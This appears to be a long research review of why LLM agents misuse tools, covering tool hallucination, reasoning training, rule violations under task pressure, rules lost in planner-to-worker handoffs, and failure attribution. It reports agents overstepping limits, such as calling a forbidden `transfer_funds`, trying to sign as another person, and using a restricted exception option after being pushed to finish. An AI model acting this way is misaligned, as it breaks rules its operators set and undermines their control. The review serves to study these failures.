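The study didn't include any proprietary models, so we can't tell from it how often the leading models of late 2026 make the same mistake. We also can't tell how strong the bias is when the right tool is available, as it is in failure A. Failure C, where `issue_refund` is missing, is closer to what SABEval measures. The tests end with the model's first decision, so a model that would notice the wrong result and correct itself gets no credit. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the bias comes from general training on text or from later training in tool calling.

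### The Reasoning Trap

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, October 2025) argues that training a model to reason makes it more likely to misuse tools. The paper studies "tool hallucination", which covers both inventing tools and using irrelevant ones.

Two test sets each contain 296 requests that a model can answer only with a particular tool. In the first set, the user names the tool but the model receives no tools. In the second, the model receives only an irrelevant tool, called a distractor. A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, marks each reply as hallucinated or correct.

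In the first of four experiments, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required it to reason and then call tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours those that earn a reward. The model's reward on such tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% without tools and from 54.7% to 100% with a distractor tool.

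The model might simply have learned to call tools everywhere, so the second experiment trained it on school mathematics problems without tools. Both hallucination rates still rose during training.

The third experiment compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. Some of the reasoning models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and others had a reasoning mode that the researchers could turn on. Yin and colleagues later added larger models.

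| Comparison | Hallucination without tools (%) | Hallucination with a distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and a 7B Qwen model that imitates R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a version that imitates R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
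| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The reasoning model did worse in every row, but some differences are tiny. For Qwen3-8B without tools, the increase from 4.1% to 5.4% is four more replies out of 296.

The fourth experiment repeated the tool training without the reasoning step. Hallucination then rose only to 41.4% without tools and 63.6% with a distractor. The model's ability to follow general instructions hardly changed after the full training, so a broad decline in ability is unlikely to explain the increase in hallucination.

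The experiments provide causal evidence that these kinds of training increase hallucination, but they are less conclusive about whether reasoning is the cause. The model trained without reasoning reached a reward of only 0.28, against 0.45 for the model trained with it, so it may have hallucinated less because the training had less effect on it. In addition, every tool task in the training could be solved with the tools supplied, so the model never earned a reward for declining. The mathematics problems all had answers too, which may have taught the model always to produce one.

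Yin and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. Mathematics training changed the activity more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, while tool training changed it by similar amounts on both. These changes accompany the rise in hallucination, but the comparison cannot show that they cause it.

### What counts as tool hallucination

The test without tools measures whether a model makes up tool use. For example, a user asks Qwen2.5-7B to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`, which doesn't exist. The model replies that it has used the tool and gives the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". This reply contains no tool call, so a harness that checks calls would have nothing to block.

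The distractor test is closer to the irrelevance test, but its score also counts replies that don't call an irrelevant tool. Yin and colleagues told the judge to count a reply as hallucinated if it used the distractor, invented a better tool or answered the question directly, so the rise from 36.2% to 56.8% could come from any of these. The paper therefore provides stronger evidence about nonexistent tools and invented results than about irrelevant tools.

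This may explain why Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, did worse on the distractor test but better on SABEval, which counts only tool calls. The two tests also use different requests and prompts, so the scoring may not be the only reason.

Later work supports the view that reasoning can reduce irrelevant calls. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted the calls a model made when none of its supplied tools applied. Reasoning reduced these calls but made the model more likely to skip a tool it needed. In the shop, a worker that reasons might call `send_message` less often when it should issue a refund, but it might also fail more often to call `issue_refund`.

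The evidence on invented tool names is mixed too. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compares two models that operate a computer and can also call tools. Over 309 tasks, the reasoning model invented no tool names and the non-reasoning model invented 97. But all 97 came from two tasks, so the models differed in this respect on only those two.

Reasoning can still make a model worse at selecting tools from a large collection. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), turning on reasoning lowered the F1 score of Qwen3.6-27B from 0.461 to 0.268, and those of two older Qwen models by smaller amounts. F1 penalises both wrong selections and omissions, so the scores don't show how much of the fall came from irrelevant tools.

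Two benchmarks provide some evidence on how reasoning affects false statements in general, though neither tests tool calls. Among the newer proprietary models in *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and with a high reasoning budget, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less with a medium reasoning budget than with a low one. Training for reasoning and reasoning for longer may therefore have different effects.

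Training examples can also make a model too reluctant to call tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes public training data in which about 16% of the examples opened without a tool call, many of them containing phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training on this data, a small model was less likely to call any tool, but no better at judging which ones fit. It rejected more irrelevant tools and also declined requests that it should have used a tool for.

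### Why models call tools they don't need

Zeng and colleagues also tested two explanations for unnecessary calls, again with mathematics problems and a code-running tool.

The first explanation is that models misjudge their own abilities. Zeng and colleagues had each model attempt each problem 1,024 times without the tool, and compared its success rate with how often it called the tool when it had the choice. A model that judged its abilities accurately would call the tool less often on problems it could solve alone, but Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even where it succeeded more than 90% of the time without the tool.

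They then trained the models to prefer solutions with few tool calls. This reduced calls by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which already had extensive training in tool use, and by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose slightly. But this training should reduce calls whatever their cause, so the reduction is weak evidence that misjudged ability caused them.

The second explanation is that training rewards only the final answer. Zeng and colleagues express the decision to call a tool as a comparison of benefits and costs. A call is worthwhile if

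P(correct with tool) − P(correct alone) > (λ/R) × extra cost of the call

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. If the reward doesn't account for cost, λ is zero and even a tiny improvement in accuracy justifies a tool call.

During training with such a reward, Qwen2.5-7B's tool use rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. In the final tests, the 7B model used 1.7 rounds instead of 5.1, and a 32B model used 1.1 instead of 2.8. Average accuracy changed by about one point in each case. The evidence for this explanation is stronger because the change in reward caused the reduction.

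This explanation doesn't extend easily to irrelevant tools. A tool that cannot help does not improve accuracy, so under the formula, the model should not call it even when λ is zero. To call it, the model would have to overestimate its usefulness. Zeng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models call irrelevant tools because they reason too little, which is almost the reverse of the argument in *The Reasoning Trap*.

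In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 also misjudges when it needs help. They asked it to describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs, with web search available. It scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could decide, it searched for 32% of the questions and scored 0.85. Perfect decisions about when to search would have scored 0.94, with searches for 39% of the questions, so GPT-5.5 searched nearly often enough but often for the wrong questions. Some of the gap is due to chance, because the perfect score uses the better of two noisy results for each question.

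An unnecessary search can also do harm. Wu and colleagues looked at 150 questions on which GPT-OSS-120B already scored highly without help. Searching lowered its score on 32% of them.

### Signals inside the model

Models sometimes call a tool even when they contain information that it is unsuitable. Malagnino and colleagues looked for this information in a model's hidden state, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable", and their opposites, to find a pattern associated with a poor fit between tool and request. They separated this pattern from the model's uncertainty about its reply.

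In four models, replacing a suitable tool with an unsuitable one strengthened the pattern, but renaming or rewording a suitable tool did not. A filter that combined the pattern with two measures of uncertainty stopped 52% of inappropriate calls in BFCL while blocking 5% of necessary ones. The best comparable method without extra training stopped 37% of inappropriate calls.

The pattern may not be specific to tools. Malagnino and colleagues also built filters from pairs unrelated to tools, such as "happy" and "unhappy", and these worked almost as well. They also didn't test whether changing the pattern would change the model's decisions, so their evidence shows only a correlation.

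Ke and colleagues could predict unwanted tool calls from as few as two of a model's neurons (internal units). But randomly selected groups of neurons predicted the calls about as well, and changing the neurons the predictor relied on had no more effect than changing others. The models' decisions did change when the researchers instead adjusted each layer towards its typical activity in correct cases.

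They applied this adjustment only when the predictor indicated a likely mistake. Across six small models, unwanted calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% in tests with either no tool or an irrelevant one, and correct calls on tasks that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. The experiment shows that internal activity controls whether a model makes a call, but it does not explain why the model calls a particular irrelevant tool.

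*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines how models choose between tools, which SABEval leaves out. It represents each tool by a typical pattern of activity inside the model. In a causal experiment on eight models, adding the difference between two tools' patterns to a model's hidden state switched the call from one tool to the other for 56–78% of the pairs tested. Models also made more wrong calls when a request's pattern was about equally close to those of two tools, though this finding is a correlation. If it holds for the shop, a vague subtask such as "return the money" would be riskier than one that clearly describes a refund, because its pattern could be about as close to that of `transfer_funds` as to that of `issue_refund`.

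## Why models break tool restrictions they have been given

In failure A, a worker refunds the customer through `transfer_funds`, which the shop's rule forbids. The tool can pay the customer, so the worker has not misjudged what the tool does. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users have reported, and puts 13.0% of reports under breaking an explicit instruction and 1.8% under bad plans. These shares may not match how often each failure occurs, because a user may notice a broken instruction more easily than a bad plan.

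Four causes could explain why a restriction fails:

- Many rules at once: the worker has to follow a long list of rules and loses track of the one about tools.
- Conflict with the task: the worker cannot finish the refund without breaking the rule.
- An unchecked condition: the rule allows a tool only in certain circumstances, and the worker calls it without finding out whether they apply.
- Loss in delegation: the planner has the rule but does not copy it into the worker's subtask.

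Several can operate together, and structural alignment bias could add to any of them if the request's details happen to fit the forbidden tool.

### Many rules at once

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine leading models on 200 tasks that combined tool use with many explicit rules. On average, each task had rules from about seven of 12 categories.

| Group | What the rules cover |
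|---|---|
| Resource | Rounds of interaction, total tool calls, calls to a particular tool |
| Behaviour | Which tool must come before another, which tools the model must call together, how many calls it may make at once |
| Toolset | Using only the supplied tools and parameters, filling in required parameters, using the right data types |
| Response | Length, format and content of the final answer |

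In one task, the model has at most 20 rounds to work out whether a certain monument is older than the telephone. It may call `philosopher_concept_identifier` only once, and must do so before it calls `historical_figure_info`. Its answer must end with a full stop. A program checks every output and, if the model breaks a rule, sends it an explanation of the violation and an instruction to try again.

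Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on scored highest for solving tasks without any violation, at 18.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% on the same measure, but 34.2% when violations it later corrected were not counted against it.

These totals are weak evidence about forbidden tools because the models most often exceeded the limit on total tool calls or left required content out of the final answer. They broke toolset rules less often, and a call outside the supplied list is to a nonexistent tool rather than a forbidden one. CCTU's nearest equivalent to a forbidden tool is one that the model has already called the maximum number of times. Ye and colleagues suggest that models overlook call limits because their training rewards finishing a task by trial and error.

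Models often failed to correct violations even after detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations, the other models corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%. Models were better at correcting toolset violations than violations involving behaviour or the final answer. In one run, the program told Seed-2.0-Pro to call certain tools together. The model reasoned that it had already called one of them, ignored the instruction and never got the information it needed.

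CCTU does not show whether having many rules makes each one harder to follow, because it does not compare the same tasks with fewer rules. Each additional rule gives a model another chance to make an error, as each additional choice of tool does. With seven independent rules, a model that broke each one 9% of the time would break at least one in about half of its tasks. On the same assumption, DeepSeek-V3.2's 86.8% corresponds to breaking each rule about 25% of the time.

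The amount of other text in the context may also matter. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a fault in a web application. Early in the conversation, each model read and acknowledged eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Gamage then let the conversation run for 5 to 25 turns before asking for a long report.

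Mistral Large 3 always included the required incident number, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Gamage found the same difference between compliance with requirements and with prohibitions in three of the four models with detailed data. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context, and the number of turns made little difference once Gamage accounted for text length.

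Gamage did not test rules about tools, but a ban on `transfer_funds` is also a prohibition, so a model might also stop following it late in a long run. However, a model has to suppress its habit of using bullet points throughout a report, whereas a worker may have only one occasion to call `transfer_funds`.

### When only stopping keeps to the rule

In failure C, `issue_refund` is missing, and `transfer_funds` would work but is forbidden. If the order qualifies for a refund, the system can follow the rule only by stopping and reporting that it cannot pay. Models often fail to do this even when they are only writing a plan.

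To test this, Sun and colleagues made 400 impossible tasks for the *Agent Planning Benchmark* by altering 100 ordinary ones. One alteration removed a tool the task needed, and another added contradictory constraints. The table shows how often six models, all from 2024 or 2025, correctly refused.

| Model | Refused when a needed tool was missing (%) | Refused when constraints contradicted each other (%) |
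|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 72 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 7 | 72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3VL-235B usually refused when the contradiction was stated explicitly, so a general unwillingness to refuse cannot explain their low scores for missing tools. They may not have noticed that the tool was missing, or may have assumed that something else would work.

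The scores count refusals, so they don't show how many of the other plans used a forbidden tool. A plan could also fail by naming a nonexistent tool or ignoring the lack of a suitable one. In a planner-worker system, any of these plans could leave a worker with a subtask it can't complete using its permitted tools.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) tests what models do in that position. Its benchmark has 97 scenarios in seven fictional organisations, including a payments company and a university. In each scenario, a user assigns a task and leaves, and the model can complete it fully only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment may need two signatures and have only one. The people who could approve it are away, so to follow the rule the model has to do what it can, then stop and report.

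Lee and colleagues had the user state the rule in the request in one version, and in another they put it only in an internal document that the request pointed to. They also ran each task with and without "persistence", meaning pressure from the harness to finish. With persistence, the harness kept its standing instructions to complete tasks and added an instruction not to stop until the work was fully done. If the model stopped early, the harness sent it back to work up to six times.

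The table shows how often 12 open models broke the rule, on average:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence (%) | With persistence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| In an internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |

Persistence increased violations in both versions, but the location of the rule made a bigger difference. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the model first used one of the organisation's work tools. A judge model read 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the model had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted.

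In one scenario, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. The software had an exception option meant only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. Gemma first tried to sign as someone else, but the software rejected this, so it stopped and reported the problem. After the harness sent it back to work twice, it noted what the option was for and used it anyway. When the user stated the rule in the request, the same model still refused to pay after the harness sent it back six times.

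Like `transfer_funds`, the exception option worked even though the rules excluded it. The most common kind of violation in the runs the judge examined was using such an option after the normal route had failed.

The evidence suggests that the models rarely mistook the harness's messages for permission from the user. Each message was labeled as not coming from the user, and the judge found that the model had read it as permission in only 4 of 91 violations. In half of the cases where a model broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before receiving any such message, so the initial instruction to finish was enough.

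Violation rates varied widely between models. Without persistence, six models broke document rules in 50–66% of runs and the other six in 0.5–6.2%. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. A conflict between the rule and the task therefore does not always lead to a violation. Lee and colleagues did not test any proprietary models, but Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

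Urgency seems to matter much less when the model can still finish the task by permitted means. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models simulated office and computing tasks under heavy time pressure. The models could take a forbidden shortcut or proceed in a permitted way. With the rules in view, they broke them in none of the 250 runs. In another set of tasks, some urgent and some not, models with the rules in view took the forbidden action in 9% of the runs where it was available. Unfinished-Bench used different models and tasks, so the contrast with its results is only suggestive.

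### Conditions that the model never checked

Many restrictions forbid a tool only in some circumstances. The shop's 30-day limit allows `issue_refund` for a 12-day-old order but not for a 45-day-old one. A worker that skips `lookup_order` can break this rule unintentionally because it hasn't checked the order's age.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (May 2026), in *MANTRA*, built a benchmark around rules of this kind. They took them from written manuals for airline and shop customer service, telephone support, aircraft cabin safety, company purchasing and a video game's doctors. A manual is written for people, so they needed a reliable way to turn it into rules that a program could check:

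1. Software divides the manual into linked passages and selects a few of them. GPT-5.4 writes a scenario from these, such as a request for a monitor that is in stock.
2. GPT-5.4 writes checks for the scenario. Each one requires a tool call, forbids one or sets the order of two calls.
3. Working separately, GPT-5.4 describes the procedure in the same passages. It states what must be true before each call and what the call changes.
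4. The constraint solver Z3 searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the procedure disagree.
5. GPT-5.4 corrects whichever of the two seems wrong, and the software repeats the search for up to five rounds.

Let C be the set of checks, W the procedure and τ a sequence of calls. The solver looks for two kinds of disagreement:

- τ satisfies every check in C but breaks W. The checks may have missed a rule.
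- τ satisfies W and every check except one. That check may be too strict.

In the monitor example, suppose the manual allows a new purchase only if the item is out of stock. If GPT-5.4 left out the check forbidding `create_purchase_order`, the solver could find a sequence that orders a new monitor and still passes, which would reveal the missing check.

The software generated 703 candidate tasks, and 285 remained after the automatic comparison and a final manual inspection. Because one model wrote both the checks and the procedure, it could have misread the manual the same way in both, and the solver would have found no disagreement between them. Anand and colleagues looked for such errors in the accepted tasks and found none.

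They ran six mostly small models on each task five times, which produced 10,895 failed checks:

| Reason for the failure | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| The model never made a required call | 58% |
| The model never made a call that an ordering rule depended on | 18% |
| The model made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The model made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| Other | 1% |

Skipped calls accounted for 76% of the failures, nearly four times as many as forbidden calls. Most skipped calls were lookups, such as checking the stock or reading an order's details. In the purchasing tasks, the forbidden call that models made most often was `create_purchase_order`, which the manual allows only after a stock check, so a model that skips the check can fail twice, once for the missing lookup and once for the purchase.

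One shop task was to exchange items on an order that could no longer be changed. The largest open model in the test, Qwen3.6, made six lookups and correctly changed nothing. Gemma 4 8B and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 looked up the order and immediately tried to change it, in all five attempts. They failed both the checks that required item lookups and the check that forbade the change. Their single lookup may already have shown that the order was closed, so missing information may not fully explain the failure even here.

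Some forbidden calls have causes other than unchecked conditions. In the three customer-service sets, the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human agent when, under the policy, the model should have handled the request itself. These models stopped working on requests too soon, which is the opposite of what happened in Unfinished-Bench.

The 20% is a share of failed checks, not the rate at which models use forbidden tools. It depends on how many checks of each kind the benchmark contains, and one mistake can fail several checks. Anand and colleagues infer the link between skipped lookups and forbidden calls from patterns in the runs. They did not test it by forcing models to make the lookups and measuring whether forbidden calls became rarer.

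A habit of looking things up first would probably not be enough. On their shop tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 never changed anything without first making a lookup, but they still passed fewer than 30% of their runs. A model has to make the lookup that shows whether the condition is met, and then act on the result.

### Rules that do not reach the worker

A planner can be given a tool restriction and still omit it from the subtask it writes. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, and no published study seems to have compared the restrictions planners receive in ordinary use with those that appear in their subtasks. The available evidence comes from the design of these systems and from experiments on related kinds of information loss.

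A worker often starts with little more than the planner's summary, so it can receive a tool more easily than the rule restricting it. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, the instructions to the main model require each sub-agent's prompt to be self-contained, but sub-agents inherit the main model's tools unless a configuration file overrides this. If the shop used the same setup, a refund worker would automatically receive `transfer_funds`, even if the planner left out the rule against using it.

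The closest evidence on how often models drop rules comes from single agents that summarise their own work. When a long run nearly fills the context window, the harness prompts the model for a summary and discards the earlier text, and the model continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, the model had to rebuild a program under three rules: it could not copy the original, it could not use the internet, and it had to write its own implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two.

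Salle and colleagues also found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Ying and colleagues suggest that this happens because a summary records progress and remaining work. A prohibition is neither, so the summary can seem complete without it.

Planners could leave tool rules out of subtasks either more or less often than summaries leave them out. A planner writing a subtask still has the rule in its context and can copy it, whereas a summary may be the only text that survives. But a subtask is supposed to be narrower than the whole job, so the planner has more reason to leave things out.

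In a separate set of 250 runs on the same urgent tasks, Ying and colleagues left the rules out of the agent's summary but kept the tools and the permitted route the same. Agents broke the rules in 62% of these runs, compared with none when the rules were in view. In one of the ten kinds of task, the agent was allowed to prepare a customer refund but not to transfer the money. Without the rule, it transferred the money in 48% of runs of this task.

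Shortening the context did not in itself cause violations. On four of the ten kinds of task, agents never broke the rules when the summary kept them, but broke them in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them. Without the rules, MiniMax-M2.7 took the forbidden action in 92% of runs and Hy4-preview in 30%, so some models often did not take it even when nothing told them not to. All of these runs used a single agent, and the experimenters chose what to remove, so the figures measure the effect of losing a rule, not how often a planner loses one.

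A rule can also reach the worker in a weaker form. The shop's planner might write "we normally refund through `issue_refund`", which names the right tool but no longer forbids `transfer_funds`. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift", where a safety rule may still appear in the text but no longer governs what the agents do.

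The experiment that comes nearest to a planner and worker is by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a different group from the one behind the *Agent Planning Benchmark*. In each of 1,296 runs on invented office tasks, a reviewer model correctly identified something that had to block an action, such as a missing approval. Another model call wrote a handoff, and an executor model chose an action from the handoff without seeing the full policy. The researchers told the model that wrote the handoff to transform the reviewer's finding in various ways. These are five of the results:

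| What the handoff did | Restriction weakened or lost (%) | Executor chose a forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the restriction on unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Fitted the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Summarised it over several stages | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Summarised it in a format meant to preserve the restriction | 27.8 | 0 |

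The first column is not an estimate for ordinary planners, because the experimenters requested the harmful changes. The second depends partly on the executor's instructions, which were to trust the handoff and not to stop for a caveat alone. A more cautious executor might have asked about the approval.

The repairs provide stronger evidence because they changed only the text of the same handoffs. The researchers ran 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, twice each, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When they restored the full restriction, which stated that work must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime, the rate fell to 0%. When they restored everything except the statement that work must stop, the rate was 7.0%. For the shop, this suggests that a subtask should include the prohibition itself, "do not use `transfer_funds`", as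 well as the name of the preferred tool.

Telling the executor to check for authorisation worked almost as well, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But it left the damaged handoffs unchanged, so another worker that received the same text without that instruction could make the original mistake.

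## How errors spread between planner and worker, and which is at fault

When the planner leaves a rule out of a subtask and the worker then makes a forbidden call, the call appears in the worker's part of the log, even though the error began with the planner. Tracing a failed run back to the agent and step responsible is called failure attribution.

### The decisive-error test

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a test that much of this research now uses. Let τ be the trajectory of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that step with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and let the later steps change in response. This gives a new trajectory, τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

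Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

In this version of the refund example, the planner has the shop's rule on tools but the workers don't. The refund worker can call both `issue_refund` and `transfer_funds`.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Assigns "Look up order 4417 and report its date and price" |
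| 2 | Lookup worker | Calls `lookup_order` and reports that the order is 12 days old and cost $60 |
| 3 | Planner | Assigns "Return the customer's $60 for order 4417" |
| 4 | Refund worker | Calls `transfer_funds`, which pays the customer |
| 5 | Refund worker | Reports "The customer has received $60" |
| 6 | Planner | Assigns "Tell the customer that we have returned the $60" |
| 7 | Message worker | Calls `send_message` |

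The run failed because the worker used a forbidden tool. Steps 1 and 2 contain no mistake. If the planner had written "Refund order 4417 with `issue_refund`; do not use `transfer_funds`" at step 3, a worker that followed the subtask would have made the permitted call and the run would have succeeded. Replacing the call at step 4 with `issue_refund` would also have saved the run. A fuller report at step 5 would have come too late, since the money had already moved. Of the two steps whose correction would have saved the run, step 3 is earlier, so the planner is at fault.

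A different tie-break can reverse this verdict. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a model to judge failed runs under several rules, one of which favours the first step that makes recovery impossible. In the refund example, the planner could have corrected its subtask until the worker sent the money, so the worker would be at fault under this rule.

The definition also has a gap when a run contains two independent mistakes. Suppose the message worker also tells the customer the wrong amount. Correcting only step 3 would leave the false message, and correcting only the message would leave the forbidden payment. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the later actions are corrected too, which makes step 3 decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue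 after the correction. On a literal reading of that version, this run has no decisive error.

People usually apply the test by reading logs. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each judging which agent and step had caused each failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore expert opinions about what would have happened, not results from rerunning the systems.

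### If the worker could have asked

The test applies only to steps a reviewer already considers mistakes. Whether step 4 is one depends on what the refund worker could have done. Without the rule or any way to ask about it, the worker could only guess between the two tools, so only the planner made a mistake.

If the harness had let workers send questions to the planner, the refund worker could have checked which tool to use, and the planner would have had the answer. Acting on a vague instruction when money was involved would then also have been a mistake. The planner would still be at fault under the earliest-step rule, because it wrote the vague subtask first.

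But the developer may have designed the system around short subtasks and told workers to ask about anything unclear. In that case, "Return the customer's $60" was an acceptable subtask, so step 3 contains no mistake, and the decisive error is the worker's failure to ask. The messages and tool calls are the same as before, but the worker is now at fault because the developer divided the responsibilities differently.

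Some evidence suggests that failing to ask for clarification matters in practice. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses the MAST classification to compare successful and failed runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. It lists failing to ask for clarification among the failures from which an agent typically cannot recover, especially with Granite and Llama models. This is a correlation, and difficult tasks could make both unclear instructions and failed runs more common.

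Another approach, used in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), divides responsibility among steps. It reruns a step with the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. If steps interact, it uses Shapley values from game theory, which average each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be changed.

The same calculation works for corrections to the refund. Suppose the vague subtask leads to the right tool in 30% of runs, and that either a clearer subtask or a question from the worker would raise that rate to 100%. Correcting the planner's step first adds 70 percentage points, and the worker's correction then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the worker's correction adds all 70. Each agent contributes 35 points on average, so they share the responsibility equally, whereas the earliest-step rule assigns all of it to the planner.

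### Three studies that disagree

Published estimates of how often the planner is at fault vary widely. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *UniACE*) examined four systems that wrote research reports, programmed, browsed the web or answered questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o was the planner in all four, and the workers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers labelled each failure by hand, attributing errors in planning or choosing a worker to the planner and errors in using tools to the worker.

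On average, 67.7% of failures were attributed to the planner. The figure was highest, at 79.0%, in the document-retrieval system, whose planner often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its workers. It was lowest, at 63.8%, in the web-browsing system, because its workers had trouble with invalid image addresses and unexpected page content.

By contrast, Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, found that the planner's subgoals were rarely at fault. Their planner writes one subgoal at a time, and a worker acts until it reaches that subgoal or stops trying. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, bad subgoals accounted for 2 of 54 failures on the kinds of task used in training, and 4 of 68 on new kinds.

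Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, studied systems built on Dify and Coze, platforms where developers connect ready-made components, called nodes, into a workflow. A node can be a language model, an agent, a tool, code or a condition that decides what runs next. The researchers chose five workflows from each platform, covering programming, product questions, travel planning and several kinds of research. They ran 1,387 test inputs and collected 293 failures, then added 14 that users had reported publicly. These 307 failures make up the AgentFail dataset.

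Three annotators identified the first decisive node in each of 307 failures and the reason it went wrong. For tasks without a definite answer, a vote among several models determined whether the run had failed. Language models and agents were responsible for more than half of the failures. The most common causes were limits in a model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly designed prompts, while improper task decomposition was relatively rare. One program-repair workflow supplied 62 of the failures, so the mix of tasks affects these results.

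| Study | Planner | What counted against the planner or plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o, directed by prompts | Any planning or routing error | 67.7% of failures on average; up to 79.0% |
| Park and Kwon | Small open model trained on expert subgoals | Incorrect or poor subgoals | 3.7% of failures on familiar kinds of task; 5.9% on new kinds |
| Ma and colleagues | Model or agent nodes within a workflow the developer laid out | Improper decomposition as the root cause | Relatively rare |

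### Why the results differ

The three results measure different things. In the systems that Zhu and colleagues examined, the planner also had to track progress, interpret the workers' reports and decide when to stop. It often lost track, which made it loop repeatedly or finish early. These count as planner failures even if the original plan was sound. The planner also had to deal with the workers' mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues say this extra burden partly explains why the planner seemed to fail more often than the workers.

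The planner in *Multi²* has a narrower job, so it is not at fault if a worker repeats a useless action while pursuing a sensible subgoal. A similar loop in one of the GPT-4o systems could be the planner's fault, because that planner was supposed to notice the lack of progress and change course.

AgentFail's categories can also miss bad plans because they record root causes. In Ma and colleagues' introductory example, a planner omits travel time, as in the Rome itinerary, because its prompt gave no constraints on how to divide the task. The root cause is then the prompt, not the plan. So bad plans may have been common even though improper decomposition was rarely the root cause. The developers had also arranged the nodes in advance, which left the models with less planning to do.

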